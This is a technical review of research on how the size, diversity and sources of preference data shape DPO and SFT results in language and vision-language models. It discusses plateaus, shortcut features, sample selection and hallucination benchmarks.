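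On this reading, the results mostly agree with Curci and colleagues. With GPT-4o as the source of chosen answers, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, as it would if the policy had learned an easy way to tell the answers apart. Wang and colleagues then tried to remove the obvious clues from the pairs in the first row, using a model that had complied with 51% of requests. Compliance was 49% after they matched the lengths of the answers, 60% after they cleaned up the formatting, and 53% after they matched the answers' relevance to the prompt. With 100 requests per test, differences of this size could be noise, and none of the remedies solved the problem.

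The ranking method is again a confound, because the three worst rows are the only ones without a reward model or a human judge. The last two rows are a fairer comparison because the same kind of reward model ranked both. The policy's own answers do better on GPT-4o's ratings for all six models, but the 11-model pool does much better on the keyword check. The keyword check is cruder, because a model can decline without using a stock phrase. Still, the two measures disagree, so it is unclear whether variety is harmful once a judge assigns the labels and they no longer depend on the source.

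The evidence for the other half of the claimed trade-off is even weaker. Wang and colleagues state that multi-model data improves performance on general tasks, but for each model, their averages over five such tests differ by at most two points between methods. They also trained separate models for the general tests, on prompts from the general dataset, so no single model gained ability at the expense of safety.

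Variety in the SFT data has mixed effects too. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) fine-tuned two Llama models on the same prompts, without DPO, using answers either from one Llama model or from four models of similar size. They measured how varied the resulting answers were by computing their perplexity under the original Llama model. Perplexity is higher when text is harder to predict. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the original's own answers scored 1.30. SFT on one generator lowered that to 1.26, and SFT on four raised it to 1.38. The models trained on four generators were also better at predicting human-written text.

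A model trained on one generator's data therefore seems to start DPO with a narrower range of answers. The squeezing effect is stronger when that range is narrow, so using a single SFT generator might make later preference training more fragile, even if none of the preference data came from that generator.

For safety, whether it was better to use one generator or several depended on the generators' size. Schaffelder and Gatt counted answers to jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around a model's refusals) that were both harmful and well written. When small models had written the SFT data, training on a single generator led to the most such answers. With larger generators, the 70-billion-parameter model trained on several of them gave more of these answers than it had with smaller ones. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that large models each have their own way of refusing, and that a model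 trained on a mixture doesn't learn a consistent policy.

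## How do the amount and the variety of preference data interact in text models?

A preference dataset can vary in its prompts as well as in the models that answer them. Developers can give the policy more updates by collecting new prompts, building more pairs from existing prompts, or training on the same pairs again, but only new prompts give it new tasks. Comparing these options is one way to find out whether a plateau comes from repetition or from too much training.

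### New prompts against new pairs

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) tested the first two options. In its pipeline, four models from a pool answer each prompt, and GPT-4o rates every answer from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including helpfulness and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average is labeled chosen, and a random lower-rated answer is labeled rejected. Each prompt gives one pair, so a larger dataset means more prompts. Scores on several benchmarks rose noticeably as the number of prompts grew. The final recipes used 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

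Lambert and colleagues also added three sets of synthetic prompts, aimed at instruction following, mathematics and coding. Only the instruction-following set raised scores on the skill it targeted, and the other two slightly lowered the overall average.

For the second option, they used UltraFeedback, which has four answers, and therefore six possible pairs, for each of about 64,000 prompts. They started with one pair per prompt, or about 64,000 pairs, then increased the total to 180,000 and then to 383,000, which is nearly every possible pair. On average, the model trained on 383,000 pairs did about as well as the one trained on 64,000. Scores fell slightly on AlpacaEval, grade-school mathematics and DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic.

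The standard Tülu 3 recipe makes one pass over the data, so six times as many pairs should mean six times as many updates. Extra updates without new prompts brought no gain, which suggests that the new prompts, not the extra updates, caused the improvement in the first experiment. The comparison is not exact, because the two experiments used different datasets.

Repetition is not the only possible reason for the flat result, since the additional pairs were also weaker. Call the four answers A, B, C and D, from best to worst, and let $g_A$ to $g_D$ be the gradients of their log-probabilities. If the original pair sets A against a random other answer, as in the Tülu 3 pipeline, its average push at the first step is

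$$\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(g_A - \tfrac{1}{3}g_B - \tfrac{1}{3}g_C - \tfrac{1}{3}g_D\Big)$$

Across all six pairs, A is chosen three times. B is chosen twice and rejected once, C is chosen once and rejected twice, and D is rejected three times. The average push per pair becomes

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}g_A + \tfrac{1}{6}g_B - \tfrac{1}{6}g_C - \tfrac{1}{2}g_D\Big)$$

Half of the pairs now have a chosen answer that isn't the best one available, so the push towards the best answer has halved. Duplicating prompts in this way therefore lowers the average quality of the chosen answers, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* found that this quality has a large effect on AlpacaEval results. The six pairs also add no new judgements, because the four ratings already determine which answer is preferred in each pair.

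Feng and Yang tried something similar with GPT-2 and Shakespeare's sonnets. Training on 65 preference pairs from unseen sonnets had raised the text-similarity score by 0.28 points. They then kept five of GPT-2's attempts per sonnet as rejected answers instead of one, which gave 325 pairs from the same 65 prompts. The model trained on this larger set did not improve on the SFT model after any of the eight passes.

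The number of updates doesn't readily explain the difference. With a batch size of 8, the model trained on the small set scored best after four passes, or about 36 updates. The model trained on the large set had not improved by the end of its first pass, or about 41 updates. But the small set's gain was no larger than the variation between random seeds. The two sets also used different kinds of rejected answers. The small set used the lowest-scoring attempt that passed a filter, while the large set used the top five, which were probably closer to Shakespeare's text. Feng and Yang attribute the result to the narrow range of prompts, but a weaker contrast between chosen and rejected answers would explain it equally well.

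### Prompts that SFT has already used

The closest test of shared prompts in text models also comes from Lambert and colleagues. They compared 100,000 prompts that the model had seen during SFT with unused prompts from the same public datasets. The two groups should therefore be similar in topic and style, and differ mainly in whether SFT had trained on them. The unused prompts gave slightly better results.

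A dataset that SFT used in full leaves no unused prompts, so the two groups may have contained different proportions of each dataset. There is also no estimate of how much scores vary between identical runs. The effect was small, and another of their experiments suggests the opposite. When they added prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the reused prompts alone gave a better average score than the reused and unused prompts together. The final 8-billion-parameter recipe left out 82,783 unused WildChat prompts, although the 70-billion-parameter recipe kept them. All the mixtures they compared scored between 60.54 and 62.27, so even large changes to the data moved the average by less than two points.

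The design also covers only some of the ways preference and supervised data can share a source. The pool of models wrote new answers to the reused prompts, so the preference pairs did not simply repeat the SFT answers. The comparison also used a single dataset size, so it could not show whether the difference between the two groups grows with the number of pairs, as it would if reused prompts made the gains level off earlier.

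*Olmo 3* describes a model that gained from preference data after imitation had stopped helping. The model, the Think version, writes out long reasoning before it answers. More SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3-32B made the model worse. When the developers paired Qwen3-32B's answers with much weaker ones from Qwen3-0.6B and ran DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model's average over ten tests rose from 70.1 to 72.7.

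Many of the prompts had probably appeared in the model's SFT data. Only 33,867 of the 200,000 came from datasets that the developers list as unused in SFT. That label seems to refer to the Instruct version's SFT data, which supplied most of the prompts, but the Think version's SFT data drew on several of the same collections. Reused prompts evidently did not prevent an improvement, but without a matching run on new prompts, it is impossible to tell whether they reduced it.

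### More samples to choose from

A developer can also generate more answers to each prompt but still keep only one pair per prompt. The prompts, the number of pairs and the number of training updates then stay the same, so any change in the result must come from which answers the developer selects.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, used this design with four Llama and Mistral models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model answered each UltraFeedback prompt many times, and a reward model scored the answers. The usual practice is to take the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. More samples should then give a better chosen answer and a clearer contrast between the two.

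For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 45.2% with five samples per prompt to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400, even though the training loss was lower with more samples.

To find out whether the chosen or the rejected answer caused the problem, Xiao and colleagues measured how many standard deviations each answer's score was from the average for its prompt. They picked seven positions on this scale and trained a separate model on each of the 21 possible pairs. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 samples, where the chosen answer is always the highest-scoring one.

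| Rejected answer | Win rate on AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|
| Lowest score of all 400 | 42.0 |
| Two standard deviations below average | 49.1 |
| One standard deviation below average | 48.3 |
| Average | 48.2 |
| One standard deviation above average | 42.3 |
| Two standard deviations above average | 28.4 |

Xiao and colleagues recommend using the answer two standard deviations below average as the rejected one. The table supports a looser rule, because any answer from there up to the average works almost equally well. The choices that clearly fail are an answer nearly as good as the chosen one and the single worst answer.

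A separate run with 200 samples also suggests that the single worst answer is a poor choice for the rejected response. Rejecting answers three or four standard deviations below average gave win rates of about 44%, close to the 43% from rejecting the lowest-scoring answer and well below the 48% at two standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, only about one answer in 740 lies more than three standard deviations below average, so with 200 samples the answer nearest to that point is usually the worst one.

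Xiao and colleagues explain the failure through the statistics of extremes. The expected gap between the best and worst of $n$ scores grows roughly as

$$2\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. They insert this gap into the DPO loss and argue that a large gap saturates the loss, which leaves little to learn except the quirks of the outliers. The step from the gap to the loss is questionable. DPO never uses the reward model's scores, so a large gap can saturate the loss only if it also makes the two answers easy for the policy to tell apart.

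That may well have happened, since the loss did fall further. If the worst of 400 answers is broken in some obvious way, such as repeating itself or stopping mid-sentence, the policy can separate the pair by avoiding that defect and learn little about the difference between a good answer and a mediocre one. The defect would then be a shortcut feature created by the selection rule, even though one model wrote both answers.

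As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues propose taking the best of all the samples as the chosen answer but the worst of only five as the rejected one. On average, the worst of five lies about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, inside the range that worked well. With this rule, the win rates of all four models rose as the number of samples grew from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop in Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. The gains were mostly in tests where a judge model compares answers. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 76.9% with five samples and 77.3% with 200, with a dip to 75.2% in between.

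### When a model runs out of new things to say

When developers keep everything a model generates, they run into a limit that selection by a reward model hides. In *Alignment, Simplified* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2024), base models, which had not been through SFT, generated preference pairs without a judge. For each query, the model described how a helpful and a harmful assistant would respond, then wrote an answer in each role. The answer in the helpful role counted as chosen.

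The labels were noisy. A separate reward model scored the helpful answer higher in 46% to 74% of pairs, depending on the model and the task. As the researchers generated more data, the average score of the helpful answers fell and the gap between helpful and harmful answers narrowed. The answers also became more alike, measured by the distance between their embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of a text). Adila and colleagues conclude that generating such data on a large scale for DPO would probably be counterproductive. They predict this from the properties of the data and did not train models with DPO on growing amounts of it.

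The fall in quality is also hard to explain. If a model answers the same kind of query in the same way, its thousandth answer comes from the same distribution as its first, so the average quality should stay level. A steady decline means something else changed, perhaps the queries or the share of answers that passed a filter. The result may therefore be specific to this procedure.

Returns can diminish even when the quality of the data stays the same. Suppose a captioner has ten equally likely captions for a photograph. Ten samples would contain 6.5 different captions on average, 20 samples would contain 8.8, and 40 would contain 9.9. The last 20 samples are as good as the first 20, but they add only about one new caption. Captioning new photographs would avoid this repetition.

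### A size curve without any extra data

The third option is to make more passes over the same pairs. Lambert and colleagues report several such runs, all on UltraFeedback and starting from the same early SFT checkpoint. They used a version of DPO that divides each answer's log-probability by the answer's length, so their $\beta$ of 5 is not comparable with the common value of 0.1. The table lists the runs by learning rate times number of passes, a crude measure of total training.

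| Passes over the data | Peak learning rate | Learning rate × passes (relative) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | 0 | 55.7 |
| 3 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.6 | 56.1 |
| 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 57.3 |
| 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 53.4 |

The scores rise and then fall below the starting point, as they might on a graph of performance against dataset size. But every DPO run used the same pairs, so the amount of training alone can produce the whole curve.

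Results were similar at the other settings. With three passes at the higher learning rate, the average was 46.8 at a $\beta$ of 2, 53.4 at 5, 55.2 at 10 and 55.7 at 15. A higher $\beta$ penalizes departures from the reference model more strongly. At 15, the penalty prevented any drop in the average but also any gain, since the SFT model scored 55.7 too.

Zephyr, by contrast, improved with three passes over UltraFeedback. The two teams used different models, tests and versions of DPO, so many things could explain the disagreement. One possibility is the amount of SFT. Zephyr had one pass of SFT, while the Tülu 3 recipe uses two, and longer DPO training harmed Zephyr when it had more than one SFT pass.

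The learning rate can change which dataset looks better. Lambert and colleagues trained their 70-billion-parameter model on two mixtures of preference data and got these averages at the two learning rates they tried with both mixtures.

| Preference mixture | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier mixture of four datasets | 71.17 | 72.74 |
| Final mixture | 74.35 | 71.14 |

The earlier mixture scores 1.6 points higher at the higher learning rate, but the final mixture scores 3.2 points higher at the lower one. The final mixture has about 334,000 pairs, and the earlier one's ingredients suggest it had around 100,000. A researcher who tested only the higher rate would have reported that tripling the data made the model worse. The better rate for the larger mixture was 2.5 times lower, which is roughly what one would expect if there is a best total amount of training. However, the mixtures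 also differ in content, and these are single runs.

In *Olmo 3*, scores on two tests peaked at 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, while scores on a third were still rising. The developers tuned dataset size and learning rate together, as a single control on the total amount of training.

A peak on such a curve could mean that the later pairs were redundant, or that the policy had already moved too far from the reference model. Halving the learning rate should distinguish the two explanations. If the later pairs are redundant, the curve should still level off at about the same number of pairs, whereas if the policy has moved too far, the peak should shift to roughly twice as many.

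The differences between tasks are also hard to interpret. Skills may need different amounts of data, but they may also change at different speeds during the same run. DPO on the 7-billion-parameter Think model raised its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 67.8 to 75.1, while its score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, fell from 77.9 to 75.9. A developer who cared mainly about instruction following would have stopped sooner or skipped DPO, and no single dataset size would suit both coding and instruction following.

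Feng and Yang's SFT results separate the effect of variety from that of the number of updates. They trained models to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, using either twenty passes over 28,300 examples or two passes over 283,000. Batch size, learning rate and number of updates were the same, but accuracy was about 83.9% with the smaller set and 86.8% with the larger one, so greater variety raised accuracy by about three points. The same experiment with preference pairs would show how much of the effect of dataset size comes from new data rather than additional updates.

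### Comparing whole datasets

Developers often choose among existing preference datasets instead of building their own. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared five public datasets by training the same models on each with identical settings, then built a new mixture, UltraMix, from all five. The table shows averages over 14 benchmarks for two models that had gone through SFT on the Tülu 3 data.

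| Preference data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 58.11 |
| HelpSteer | 50.44 | 57.02 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 58.39 |
| ORPO mixture | 52.09 | 58.52 |
| Tülu 3 preference data | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| UltraMix, 170,000 pairs | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| UltraMix, 187,000 pairs | 55.36 | 61.62 |
| UltraMix, 190,000 pairs | 56.04 | 62.05 |

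The Tülu 3 data, with about 270,000 pairs, did best among the existing datasets, but size does not explain the whole ranking. The ORPO mixture, with about 40,000 pairs, beat UltraFeedback, which has more than 60,000.

Training on a narrow range of prompts can lower a model's scores on other tasks. Code-Preference-Pairs contains only programming tasks. Training on it raised the Llama model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 57.9 to 70.7, but lowered its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 55.0 to 45.1, and on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, from 76.4 to 69.9. These changes almost cancelled out, so the Llama average looks like a plateau. The Qwen model improved on HumanEval by a similar amount and lost nothing on the science questions, so the damage depends on the model as well as the data.

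To build UltraMix, Djuhera and colleagues had a Llama model rate the quality and difficulty of each prompt and a reward model score both answers. In every dataset except the programming one, the reward model scored the rejected answer higher than the chosen one in 20% to 30% of pairs. They dropped those pairs, along with poorly written prompts, very easy prompts, duplicates and pairs whose chosen answer had a low score. This left 170,000 pairs. They then added 17,000 pairs on mathematics and programming, followed by 3,000 on reasoning and requests for information.

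The final mixture is 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 data, but both models scored more than two points higher when trained on the mixture. Six other models, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, also scored higher with it, by 1.1 to 1.9 points.

The reason is harder to identify, because UltraMix changes several things at once. It has fewer wrong labels, less duplication and a different balance of tasks. It also gives the policy 30% fewer updates at the same settings, which could help if the Tülu 3 data trains the model for too long. The intermediate versions are evidence against fewer updates being the main advantage, because growing the mixture from 170,000 pairs to 190,000 raised the scores by 1.9 points for Llama and 1.6 for Qwen.

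The last 3,000 pairs, less than 2% of the data, seem to account for a surprisingly large share of that gain. Adding them raised 13 of the 14 scores for each model. Random error on individual tests is unlikely to explain such a consistent rise, but chance differences between two training runs can also affect most tests together. Repeated runs would be needed to tell whether so few pairs can have such a large effect.

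These results also provide an indirect test of whether preference data helps less when its prompts are reused from SFT. About half of the Tülu 3 preference pairs use prompts from the Tülu 3 SFT data, which the Llama and Qwen models had already seen. The Tülu 3 developers list UltraFeedback as a separate source. If preference data helped much less when its prompts were familiar, the Tülu 3 data should have lost some of its advantage over UltraFeedback on these two models. Its advantage was 2.6 points for Llama and 1.2 for Qwen, compared with 0.2 to 1.3 points on the six models with other SFT data. The models differ in many other ways, and some of the six may have seen the same prompts too, but these results show no sign that reusing prompts makes preference data much less effective.

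## What happens to vision-language models as preference data grow?

A vision-language model may still have a lot to learn from a photograph it has already trained on, because the photograph contains far more than any one caption mentions. Even so, two research teams report that their models stopped gaining much from added preference data, one beyond 15,000 to 20,000 examples and the other by 218,000. Two other teams saw scores still rising with the largest dataset they tried.

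### Preference data from the SFT mixture

The overlap is most direct in an experiment from *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision* (2024). Zhu, Wang and colleagues further trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, on three datasets. OCRVQA contains questions about book covers with answers of a word or a phrase, TextCaps contains one-sentence captions, and LLaVA-150k contains answers of around 100 tokens that GPT-4 wrote from human annotations of photographs.

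LLaVA-1.5 had already trained on data from all three datasets. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) added OCRVQA and TextCaps to the original LLaVA conversations when they built the model. The final SFT mixture of 665,000 examples includes about 158,000 LLaVA conversations, 80,000 examples from OCRVQA and 22,000 from TextCaps, together almost two-fifths of the total. The OCRVQA portion is a sample of that dataset, so some of the book covers in the later experiment may have been new to the model.

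Zhu and colleagues compared continued SFT on the datasets' own answers with three forms of DPO. In GT-DPO (for "ground truth"), as in SPIN, the dataset's answer is chosen and the model's own answer is rejected, so if an image had appeared in SFT, its chosen answer had too. The other two forms use only the model's own answers. SeVa pairs the model's normal answer with a worse one it gives when shown a distorted copy of the image. SIMA has the model rank its own answers.

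The table shows the total change from LLaVA-1.5's starting scores across eight benchmarks, with 5,000 and 10,000 training examples. The last row, nSFT, is the method Zhu and colleagues propose.

| Training | OCRVQA | TextCaps | LLaVA-150k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued SFT | 0.6 → 1.1 | 2.6 → 1.0 | 0.6 → 3.7 |
| GT-DPO | 2.1 → 2.3 | 6.1 → 7.9 | 8.9 → 4.8 |
| SeVa | 8.9 → 11.6 | 9.5 → 13.4 | 9.2 → 8.3 |
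| SIMA | 6.5 → 8.9 | 8.7 → 9.2 | 10.0 → 13.3 |
| nSFT | 10.7 → 14.4 | 11.6 → 16.2 | 13.3 → 18.7 |

All nine combinations of a DPO method and a dataset improved the total score, despite the overlap. Returns diminished well before 15,000 examples. The first 5,000 added 7.8 points on average, but the next 5,000 added only 1.1.

Both totals that fell are for LLaVA-150k. The larger fall, for GT-DPO, comes mostly from tests for invented details. CHAIR, which measures how often a model's descriptions mention objects that are not in the image, worsened from 28.5 to 30.7. MMHal, on which a judge model rates answers from 0 to 6, dropped from 2.94 to 2.80, the same as LLaVA-1.5's starting score. But SIMA improved on both tests when its data from the same dataset doubled, so familiar images can't fully explain the fall. GT-DPO also reused the SFT answers, which is consistent with the idea that a model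 learns less from a pair when it has already learned the chosen answer. However, GT-DPO kept improving with more TextCaps data, where the answers were just as familiar. Each result comes from a single run, so a difference between two of them could easily be due to chance.

The totals also don't reflect one large loss, because they exclude a ninth benchmark, MME, whose scores run into the thousands. Training with GT-DPO on OCRVQA lowered the MME score from 1,510 to 1,339 with 5,000 examples, and to 1,412 with 10,000.

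Continued SFT gained the least, as one would expect from repeating familiar answers. This was partly because the model drifted from its starting predictions. After SFT on 5,000 TextCaps examples, the score on TextVQA, a benchmark of questions about writing in images, fell from 58.0 to 56.6. When Zhu and colleagues added a penalty for this drift, the score fell only to 57.8. DPO has a similar constraint built in, so its advantage over plain SFT doesn't come only from the rejected answers.

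The nSFT results are evidence that LLaVA-1.5 could still learn from these images. In nSFT, GPT-4 compares the model's answer with the dataset's, finds the mistakes, and writes questions and answers that correct them. The model then trains on these corrections with ordinary SFT. For OCRVQA, a simple rule is enough. If the model mistakes a travel book for a recipe book, the new data includes questions about both genres. Doubling the data raised the nSFT totals by 3.7 to 5.4 points. The comparison with DPO favours nSFT, because DPO had no help from GPT-4 in locating the errors.

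In their supplement, Zhu and colleagues write that adding data has less effect beyond 15,000 to 20,000 examples. They guess that the data lacks diversity because LLaVA-1.5 had already been trained on part of it during SFT, and they leave the question to future work. Their published comparisons of dataset size cover only 2,500 to 10,000 examples, so those results don't show the weakening. They also never varied how much of the preference data had been used in SFT. As further support, they mention that most earlier preference studies used fewer than 20,000 examples, but a team may keep its dataset small to save money.

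The preference data and supervised data do overlap, but familiarity by itself does not explain why gains would weaken at a particular dataset size. The first 5,000 TextCaps examples were as familiar to the model as any later ones, and they brought the largest gains. Earlier exposure could reduce the gains at every size. For gains to level off at 15,000 examples, something must build up during preference training itself, such as the number of updates or the number of similar pairs.

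Liu and colleagues removed up to 75% of LLaVA-1.5's training mixture at random, and performance did not drop significantly. Extra examples from these datasets may therefore add little because they are similar to what the model has already trained on, even if it has never seen those particular examples.

### A plateau on new images

Tencent's captioner levelled off with much less overlap between its SFT and preference images. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B with ten passes of SFT on 43,408 captions that GPT-4o had written and people had checked. For the preference data, they drew 300,000 images at random from the same public collections as the SFT images. Those collections hold many millions of images, so few can have appeared in both stages.

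The SFT model wrote eight captions for each image. The team picked the best and the worst using a critic built from two 72-billion-parameter models. One model split each caption into details, and the other checked each detail against the image. The team then dropped pairs until the chosen and rejected captions had similar lengths overall, so that length would not predict the label. This left 218,000 pairs, enough for about 3,400 updates in a single pass.

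Their main measure was the share of captions in which GPT-4o found no invented details. When that share levelled off, they switched to what they call continuous DPO. They made the current policy the new reference model, used it to caption another 200,000 images, and resumed training on 139,000 new pairs. This raised the share by 3.4 points.

The 29.53-point gain that Zhang and colleagues credit to DPO seems to include the 3.4 points they list as a further improvement. They give a starting rate of 48.33% and a rate of 77.9% for the final captioner, which is 48.33 plus 29.53. If so, the plateau was at about 74.5%, some 26 points above the start. Those 26 points also include any gain from SFT, because 48.33% is the rate for Qwen2-VL-7B before any fine-tuning.

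Zhang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the fixed reference model. They say the implicit reward barely changes as the dataset grows, and the policy settles into a local optimum. This can be only part of the reason, because a pair's weight also depends on the policy. A new pair starts below full weight only if the policy has already learned from earlier pairs to favour captions like the chosen one. Updating the reference model restores the full weight.

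Another explanation is that the rejected captions become outdated as the policy changes. The SFT model wrote all 218,000 of them before DPO began. If, a third of the way through training, the policy stops mentioning dogs that aren't in the image, training on later pairs that reject this mistake corrects little. If the updated policy wrote new captions, the data would include the mistakes it still makes.

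Continuous DPO changes the reference model and the captions together, adds new images and about 2,200 more updates, and restarts the learning-rate schedule. Without a comparison run on 139,000 more pairs from the original SFT model, with the original reference model, the gain of 3.4 points cannot be attributed to any one of these changes. The gain is also not much larger than the likely error. If the test used 1,000 captions, as the team's comparison of caption datasets did, the difference between two independent samples would have a standard error of about 1.9 points, though captioning the same images both times would reduce it.

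The measure itself also bends the curve. A caption counts as a success only if every detail is right. Suppose a caption has eight details and each is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others. The success rate is then

$$(1-e)^8$$

If $e$ is 8.6%, the rate is 49%, close to the untuned model's. Halving $e$ three times raises the rate to 70%, then 84%, then 92%. The gains shrink from 22 points to 14 and then 8, although each step removes half of the remaining errors. Some slowing is therefore expected even when the error rate keeps falling by the same proportion, but a completely flat stretch would still mean that the error rate had stopped falling.

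### Curves that were still rising

Fu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization*, also started from LLaVA-1.5-7B, but they took their chosen answers from other sources. Most were long captions written by GPT-4V, and the rest were descriptions that ChatGPT had refined from human annotations. Some of the images may still have appeared in LLaVA-1.5's SFT data, because that mixture includes Visual Genome, one of the two collections they used.

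LLaVA-1.5 generated the rejected answers under conditions designed to cause mistakes. For 10,000 pairs, Fu and colleagues restricted it to the parts of the image it had attended to least. For 6,000, they cut the ending off a good caption and had the model continue it several times, since long descriptions tend to become less faithful to the image. For the last 6,000, they put false statements about the image before the question.

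In one study, researchers trained a vision-language model on subsets of different sizes, with three kinds of preference pairs in constant proportion, and results improved up to the full set of 22,000 pairs. With the full set, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 51.2% to 16.6%. A model can lower this share by describing less, but on AMBER, a separate test for invented details, this model's captions still covered 50.2% of the objects in the images, compared with 51.8% before. Its score on short questions about images also rose from 74.5 to 84.1, although it had trained only on descriptions.

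The effect of adding data depended heavily on the kind of pair. With only the 6,000 false-statement pairs, 51.2% of captions mentioned absent objects, no better than at the start. Adding the 6,000 long-caption pairs lowered the rate to 28.4%, and adding the remaining 10,000 pairs lowered it to 16.6%.

This curve is weak evidence against a plateau at 15,000 to 20,000 examples, because it ends at 22,000. It is better evidence that LLaVA-1.5 had plenty of room to improve. Zhu and colleagues report CHAIR as the average of two rates, one per mentioned object and one per caption. Averaging the same two rates from Fu and colleagues gives 32.7 for the untuned model, close to the 32.0 that Zhu and colleagues report. The best DPO run on familiar data reached 26.2 with 10,000 examples, whereas the targeted pairs reached 10.9 with 22,000. Doubling the data is unlikely to explain this gap, since the second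 5,000 examples added little to Zhu and colleagues' totals. The new captions and the deliberately provoked mistakes are the likelier reasons, but their effects can't be separated by comparing these two studies.

In the targeted pairs, another model always supplied the chosen answer and LLaVA-1.5 always supplied the rejected one, so style alone could reveal the label. The policy might then learn to tell the answers apart without using the image, a failure that earlier work on the mDPO method documented. The improvement on short questions suggests that the policy did learn something about images, though it may have learned stylistic cues too.

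The longest rising curve comes from *Same Semantics, Different Paths* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studied the unusual task of reading long documents as images of their pages. This takes about 2.5 times fewer tokens than reading the text, but Qwen3-VL-8B does much worse at it. On VTCBench, which tests finding facts, reasoning over long passages and remembering conversations, the model scored 35.10 with page images and 55.60 with text.

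Liang and colleagues used this gap to make preference pairs. They had the model answer each question once from the text and once from the page images, then marked the text-based answer as chosen and the image-based answer as rejected. They dropped examples on which the model was wrong even with the text. During DPO, the model receives only the page images, so it learns to answer as if it had read the text.

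| Training examples | DPO | SFT on the text-based answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.10 | 35.10 |
| 10,000 | 43.29 | 45.37 |
| 30,000 | 50.27 | – |
| 100,000 | 53.77 | 48.43 |

DPO's gains slowed as preference data grew, although Liang and colleagues describe the curve as scaling steadily. Going from 10,000 to 30,000 examples added 7.0 points, while going from 30,000 to 100,000 added 3.5, so the slope on a logarithmic scale fell by about half. Some slowing is natural, since DPO had closed 91% of the gap to the text-based score by the end.

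The model can exceed its text-based score, though. After training on 100,000 examples, it scored 44.17 on reasoning and 34.14 on memory from page images, compared with 37.26 and 30.36 from text before training. Only fact-finding stayed well below its text-based score, at 83.01 compared with 99.17. The model overtook the version of itself that wrote the chosen answers partly because the filter removed that version's mistakes. The training examples also closely resemble the benchmark's tasks, although the facts to be found were different. On four other benchmarks, which resemble the training examples less, DPO raised scores by 1.5 to 7.2 points.

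In this experiment, the same model, with the same weights, wrote both answers in every pair, yet preference data remained useful up to 100,000 examples. A shared generator evidently does not cause an early plateau by itself. The chosen answers contained information the policy lacked, because the model had written them from an easier form of the prompt. A captioner that writes both captions from the same photograph has no such advantage, so all the new information must come from the critic's choice between them.

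### The same answers with and without a comparison

Liang and colleagues compared SFT and DPO using the same chosen answers, with DPO also given a rejected answer for each. SFT was 2 points ahead with 10,000 examples, but DPO was 5 points ahead with 100,000. SFT learned the easy part of the task sooner, and the comparison with rejected answers became more valuable as the data grew. SFT also lowered the score on one outside test, 2WikiMultihopQA, where a question requires facts from several documents, from 40.94 to 36.31, while DPO raised it to 48.16.

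Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Metis-SPECS*, compared what a model learns from chosen answers alone with what it learns from the same answers paired with rejected ones. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 9,155 examples, using SFT on the chosen answers, DPO on the pairs, or a combined loss. They ran DPO without a prior SFT stage, so the experiment compares the two methods directly.

The two answers in each pair differed mainly in form. Both reached the correct result, but only the chosen one kept its reasoning and final answer inside the required tags. Chen and colleagues tested each model with the training format and with a prompt that asked for differently named tags. SFT learned the training format fastest but did poorly with the new one. DPO was slower at first but did better with the new format. The combined loss did best overall.

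To put both tests into one number, they took the gain over the untrained model in the familiar format, $G_{\mathrm{in}}$, and in the new one, $G_{\mathrm{out}}$, and computed

$$\frac{5\,G_{\mathrm{in}}\,G_{\mathrm{out}}}{4\,G_{\mathrm{in}} + G_{\mathrm{out}}}$$

This measure averages the gains in the two formats, giving more weight to the smaller gain and to the new format. A model that gains 0.4 in the familiar format and 0.1 in the new one scores 0.12, while a model with the reverse pattern scores 0.25. The difference between DPO and SFT on this measure grew during training. Because the run made a single pass through the data, in about 140 updates, the model had also seen more examples at each later step.

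SFT was therefore overfitting in the sense that more data made the model better at the exact format it had practised without a matching improvement elsewhere. However, the test changed only the names of the tags, so it measures how flexibly a model follows instructions about format. It gives little evidence about whether the model had overfitted to particular images or to the content of the answers.

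The benefit lasted when Chen and colleagues continued training with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct and properly formatted answers. The model that started with SFT finished with an average of 47.65 over five benchmarks, and the one that started with the combined loss finished with 50.02. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the original model gave 47.87, so the SFT stage brought no improvement. Over two-fifths of the gap between the SFT and combined-loss models comes from one benchmark, MathVerse, where they scored 43.60 and 48.73.

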